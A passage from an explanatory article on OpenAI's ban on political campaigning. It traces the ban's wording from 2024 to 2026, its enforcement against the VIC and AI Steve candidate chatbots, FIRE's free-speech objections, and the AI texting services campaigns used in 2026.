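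The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil liberties group, argues against laws on AI in elections in general. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that AI is a tool for expression like the printing press or the camera, and that existing laws against fraud, defamation and election interference already cover the real harms. It cites *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal court struck down a California law on AI-generated election content. The court found that both the law's restrictions and its disclosure requirements violated the First Amendment, and stressed that satire, parody and criticism of officials are protected.

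FIRE also opposes laws that would make chatbots warn every user that they are AI. By this reasoning, a state should not require even the notice that Dean.Bot displayed voluntarily.

Kramer's robocall gives mixed support to the claim that existing law is enough. The fine and the civil judgment relied on older laws about caller ID, phone calls and voter intimidation, but the jury acquitted him and he has refused to pay. The problem may be weak enforcement more than the lack of a law about AI. Dean.Bot did nothing comparable, since it didn't fake a phone number or tell anyone to stay at home.

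Very little of the constitutional argument applies to OpenAI, a private company that may decide how customers use its models. FIRE's position supports its right to make that choice. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* compares the engineers who build AI systems with writers and directors, and objects when officials push them to change what their models say. Its main example is a letter from Missouri's attorney general threatening to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A law that forced OpenAI to supply Dean.Bot would face much the same objection.

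A practical worry remains, because a few companies make the best models and their rules can determine which political tools exist. This was not much of a threat to We Deserve Better in January 2024, since it could turn to open-source models. But OpenAI's decision also led Delphi to ban political customers, including any that would have had their candidate's consent and been happy to use another company's model.

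Phillips held a position between OpenAI's and FIRE's. He supported campaign use of AI but also said, "We should have AI regulations already for political campaigns." He did not specify which rules he wanted. Requiring consent and a clear label would be consistent with what he said, and would be less restrictive of candidate chatbots than OpenAI's ban.

Phillips was also the sort of candidate a chatbot might help. A well-known incumbent gets attention easily, whereas a CBS reporter photographed Phillips sitting alone in his campaign truck after no voters came to meet him. A chatbot can talk to visitors to a website at any hour and at little cost, but people have to find the website first, and We Deserve Better was spending millions on advertising. A ban is probably a heavier burden on a local candidate with no staff and almost no money.

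Voters could get some of the same help from a chatbot that doesn't imitate anyone. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes one that uses existing models with detailed instructions to inform people about the choices in a primary. It can gather public information on request and explain it at the reader's level, in many languages. Its designers acknowledge that it may still state falsehoods with confidence or show political bias. But it doesn't present those errors as a candidate's words, and it can include little-known candidates alongside famous ones.

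A narrower rule than OpenAI's would allow a candidate's own campaign to run a labelled bot if the candidate had approved it and the bot gave sources for its answers. This rule would still have banned Dean.Bot, because the candidate's campaign did not build it, but the local candidate with no staff could have used a bot.

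## How has OpenAI applied the ban since?

OpenAI has kept the campaigning ban and used it against candidates' own chatbots as well as their supporters'. It reworded the rule in October 2025, and its guidance for the 2026 elections lists public-facing campaign chatbots among the prohibited uses. Enforcement has been inconsistent. One candidate who lost his account rebuilt his bot on ChatGPT within hours. By 2026 dozens of campaigns were using chatbots to text voters, though perhaps not with OpenAI's models.

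### VIC and AI Steve

Victor Miller, who worked at the public library in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor in 2024 on a promise to let a chatbot make the decisions. He built the chatbot, VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), as a custom GPT and gave it the city's ordinances. The idea came to him after the city refused his anonymous request for public records, according to the Washington Post report *Mayoral candidate vows to let VIC, an AI bot, run Wyoming's capital* (Rosenzweig-Ziff and Sampson, 2024). He thought an AI would have known the law. If he won, VIC would decide whether to sign or veto legislation, and Miller, who called himself its "meat avatar", would shake hands and go to ribbon-cuttings.

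OpenAI learned of the campaign from local news in June. It said it had "taken action against this GPT" for breaking its policies on political campaigning, according to the Wyoming Tribune Eagle's *OpenAI to pull the plug on AI mayor candidate*. But VIC still worked when the paper interviewed Miller on 13 June. He asked the bot whether OpenAI had shut it down, and it advised him to follow the terms of service and perhaps raise any concerns with the company.

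OpenAI then removed the public version but let Miller keep using VIC from his own account. He told Kelly in the CNN report *Mayor AI?* that he would take it to a library with a microphone so that voters could question it. For about a week, voters couldn't reach the bot online, but Miller could still campaign with it. When the Post asked OpenAI why, a spokesperson said she needed more information. OpenAI closed Miller's account that night, 26 June.

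The library event was the next day. Miller opened another ChatGPT account with a different email address, uploaded the city codes again and had a second VIC running within hours. It answered the audience's questions almost exactly as he had planned. OpenAI had told the Post that it would watch for copies of VIC, but it would not explain how. In late August Miller told Thier that the new bot still worked and that Altman had not found him yet (*The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, 2024). He had just received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%. GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election* reports that he finished fourth of six candidates.

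OpenAI also acted that June against AI Steve, the chatbot of Steve Endacott, who was running for the British Parliament as an independent. Endacott was the chairman of Neural Voice, an AI company. Voters could use his website to question AI Steve, leave opinions and help write his policies. If someone asked about a subject he had no policy on, the bot ran a search and proposed one. Kelly reported that the website stayed up after OpenAI acted but that the tool no longer used ChatGPT. Endacott came last in Brighton Pavilion with 179 votes, according to NDTV's *UK Says No To AI. Virtual Candidate Finishes Last In Polls* (2024).

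In both cases OpenAI cited political campaigning and did not mention impersonation. VIC didn't imitate a real person, and Endacott had agreed to his bot, since he launched it himself. OpenAI had cited both rules against Dean.Bot, which left it slightly unclear whether campaigning alone was enough to break the rules. The two later cases show that a candidate who builds his own bot and tells everyone it is an AI still breaks the campaigning ban.

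Closing an account may achieve little. Miller had threatened to move VIC to Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so Meta can't cut off a particular user. Instead he used a new email address, which was less work. Endacott did change models, and his bot kept running. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI and democracy at the Brookings Institution, told the Post that other companies had no such ban, which made it "nearly impossible" to shut down a campaign like Miller's.

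Delphi had stopped serving political customers altogether after losing its account in January. But unlike Miller, a hobbyist who enjoyed the fight, Delphi had a business to protect.

### The rule in 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate lists of rules with a single set for all its products. The new rules prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (discouraging people from voting). They omit the example in the January 2024 clause, which was campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. The version of the usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 repeats the prohibition word for word.

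OpenAI did not mean this literally. A literal reading would stop a campaign from using ChatGPT for almost anything, but OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits only "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and allows campaigns to use the company's tools for planning, translation and everyday writing. In June, Bernard (2026) noticed in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that this statement was narrower than the formal policy.

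OpenAI's usage policies now link the term "political campaigning" to a help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which defines it as generating or distributing campaign messaging at scale, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. The restrictions apply to all users, including those who don't work for an official campaign.

The article allows campaign staff to use OpenAI's models to write internal memos, summarise polls, analyse data and write code. They may also get help with a speech, script or talking points, as long as a person will deliver them.

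OpenAI prohibits using its models to create campaign emails, texts, direct messages and robocalls, or to distribute them automatically. A campaign may not use the models to write different messages for different groups of voters, "even if a human reviews them", or to decide which voter should get which message. It also may not build public-facing chatbots, agents or other automated systems that interact with voters, donors or the media.

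This is much clearer than the 2023 text. It rules out writing fundraising emails for dozens of campaigns, which a forum user had asked about at the time. But OpenAI still gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". A staff member can probably treat help with one email to one county chair as everyday writing. It is less clear whether an email to 300 local supporters would count.

### Dean.Bot under the 2026 rule

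Dean.Bot would clearly break the current rule. The restrictions apply to everyone, so it makes no difference that We Deserve Better was a super PAC and not Phillips's campaign. A friendly imitation of a candidate, paid for by people trying to elect him, advocates for him at least by implication, even if its opening notice calls it educational. The help article lists public-facing campaign chatbots as an example of what it prohibits, which rules out the argument that a conversation with one visitor at a time is not scaled messaging. Neither Phillips's written consent nor the notice would have made the bot acceptable.

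The impersonation charge would be weaker now than in January 2024. OpenAI now prohibits using a person's voice or likeness without consent only where it "could confuse authenticity". Delphi could reply that every visitor had confirmed reading a notice that the voice was an AI. OpenAI could answer that a recorded clip would not include the notice. It could also rely on a separate ban on "impersonation", which its policies list alongside fraud and scams but do not define.

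A developer who used OpenAI's coding tools to build a campaign chatbot would probably break the rule even if the finished bot ran on Llama, because the help article prohibits building such bots. OpenAI would be unlikely to find out. The super PAC could, however, ask ChatGPT to draft a speech praising Phillips and have a volunteer read it to voters.

### A different reason for the same ban

In January 2024 OpenAI justified the ban by saying it did not yet know how effective its tools were at personalised persuasion. Experiments can answer that question, and researchers have since made a good start. In the 2026 help article, OpenAI gives another reason for the limits, which is to allow "the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI". The election statement similarly says that campaigns, companies and policymakers are still working out norms for AI in politics.

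The new reason, a worry about voters being swamped with cheap automated messages, fits the scope of the ban better than a worry about personalised persuasion, because the ban also stops a campaign from using ChatGPT to write one identical text message for a million people. But the new reason is much harder to test. Neither document says how anyone would know that society had adapted, so the ban could stay provisional for a very long time.

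OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests new models for severe risks, used to include persuasion among those risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would address the risk in other ways, including through its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying. This made enforcing those restrictions much more important.

### How well the ban holds

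In 2024 researchers at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to produce personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes. They concluded that OpenAI's policies did not appear to be enforced. That conclusion was too sweeping, since OpenAI had acted against Dean.Bot and would soon act against VIC. Mozilla had tested whether the model would refuse a request, but OpenAI could still close an account after the model had answered. Even so, the result was much the same as the Post's in the summer of 2023, before either the new wording or the promises of January 2024.

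OpenAI now defines a violation mostly by how people use the text, which ChatGPT usually can't determine from the request. A user who asks for a paragraph praising a candidate might read it aloud at a rally or send it to 100,000 phones. Answering every such request would help people break the rule, but refusing them all would block speechwriting that the rule allows, so stricter refusals would not easily fix the problem.

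One of the rule's distinctions can seem arbitrary. A candidate may go on national television and read a speech written by ChatGPT, but may not use ChatGPT to write separate emails for farmers and teachers in one small district, however carefully staff check them. The distinction has some logic, because a human speaker limits how many different messages a campaign can deliver, and everyone hears the same speech. But it doesn't depend on whether a message is true, and it depends only loosely on how many people the message reaches.

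The election statement says OpenAI has improved its detection since 2024 and has regularly published reports on misuse since February of that year. It doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI has closed for ordinary campaigning. Journalists noticed both VIC and Dean.Bot before OpenAI did.

### Chatbots that text voters

By 2026 the typical candidate chatbot had moved from a website to text messages. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, an NPR report from July (Javaid, 2026), described several companies that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold thousands of conversations at once. According to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. The bots also record what voters care about, and campaigns use that information to shape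 later messages. Ladjevardian had hoped to sell campaigns much the same service in 2023.

Convos, one of these companies, worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It aimed to work with more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. Its largest reported job was the Wisconsin Supreme Court race, where Defend Our Courts PAC, a Democratic-aligned group, hired it to text more than a million voters in support of Chris Taylor. Convos trained the bot on Taylor's record and positions, according to Deseret News (2026), and the bot had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. As with Dean.Bot, the customer was an outside group rather than the candidate, but this bot texted voters directly, while voters had to find Dean.Bot themselves.

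Even so, only about 1% of the people texted had a conversation. Vector Political, a competitor, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a similar ratio. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures are consistent if the company counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. Taylor won easily, but these numbers are not evidence that the bot contributed much to the win.

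Candidates who dislike AI have used the bots too. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. His campaign still used chatbots to text voters, which he called probably its most complicated decision. He saw them as another way to make people feel heard.

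Older texting companies object. Josh Justice runs Peerly, which relies on people to send messages. He told Javaid that using generative AI to communicate with voters was unethical, and that a disclaimer would make it a lot better but would defeat the original purpose of political texting. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, worried that users could lead a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men compete with the companies they criticise, but Rifkin's worry is reasonable given what people did with Hutchinson's chatbot in its first hours.

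Convos says it tells people they are texting with an AI. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the company reported that some recipients had longer conversations when they knew. This is a seller's anecdote, but it is consistent with the experiments in which chatbots persuaded people who knew they were talking to an AI. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message. Disclosure is the sort of adaptation OpenAI says it is allowing time for, and it may eventually weaken the case for a complete ban.

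If any of these services used OpenAI's models, it would break the rule, because the help article prohibits both automated campaign texts and chatbots that talk to voters. Neither Javaid nor Deseret News names the models these services use. Akillion, another of the companies, lets its customers run their own language models, which could include open-weight ones. A business with 50 campaigns as clients would take a serious risk by depending on OpenAI, since one closed account could cut off service to all of them in the last week before an election.

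OpenAI would also find a violation here harder to spot than Dean.Bot or VIC. Those bots' makers wanted publicity, and any reporter could try Dean.Bot on its website. Text conversations are private, and the companies told Javaid that their clients aren't keen on going public, partly because they don't know how voters will react.

### Other companies' rules

A campaign that wants a chatbot doesn't have to use OpenAI. In his June 2026 comparison, Bernard found that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also prohibits use for political campaigns. But Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policies, and its chatbot would readily endorse candidates. Llama's acceptable use policy prohibits creating or promoting disinformation, but that rule would not obviously cover an honest candidate chatbot.

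According to Bernard, Anthropic has election rules similar to OpenAI's and enforces them with classifiers and a threat intelligence team. It has also published more detail about its testing. The company checked how its models respond to legitimate and illegitimate election requests, including attempts to have AI agents run a campaign on their own.

Political parties also have their own rules. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but allows Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). An official said the exception was made partly because Gemini integrates well with other software.
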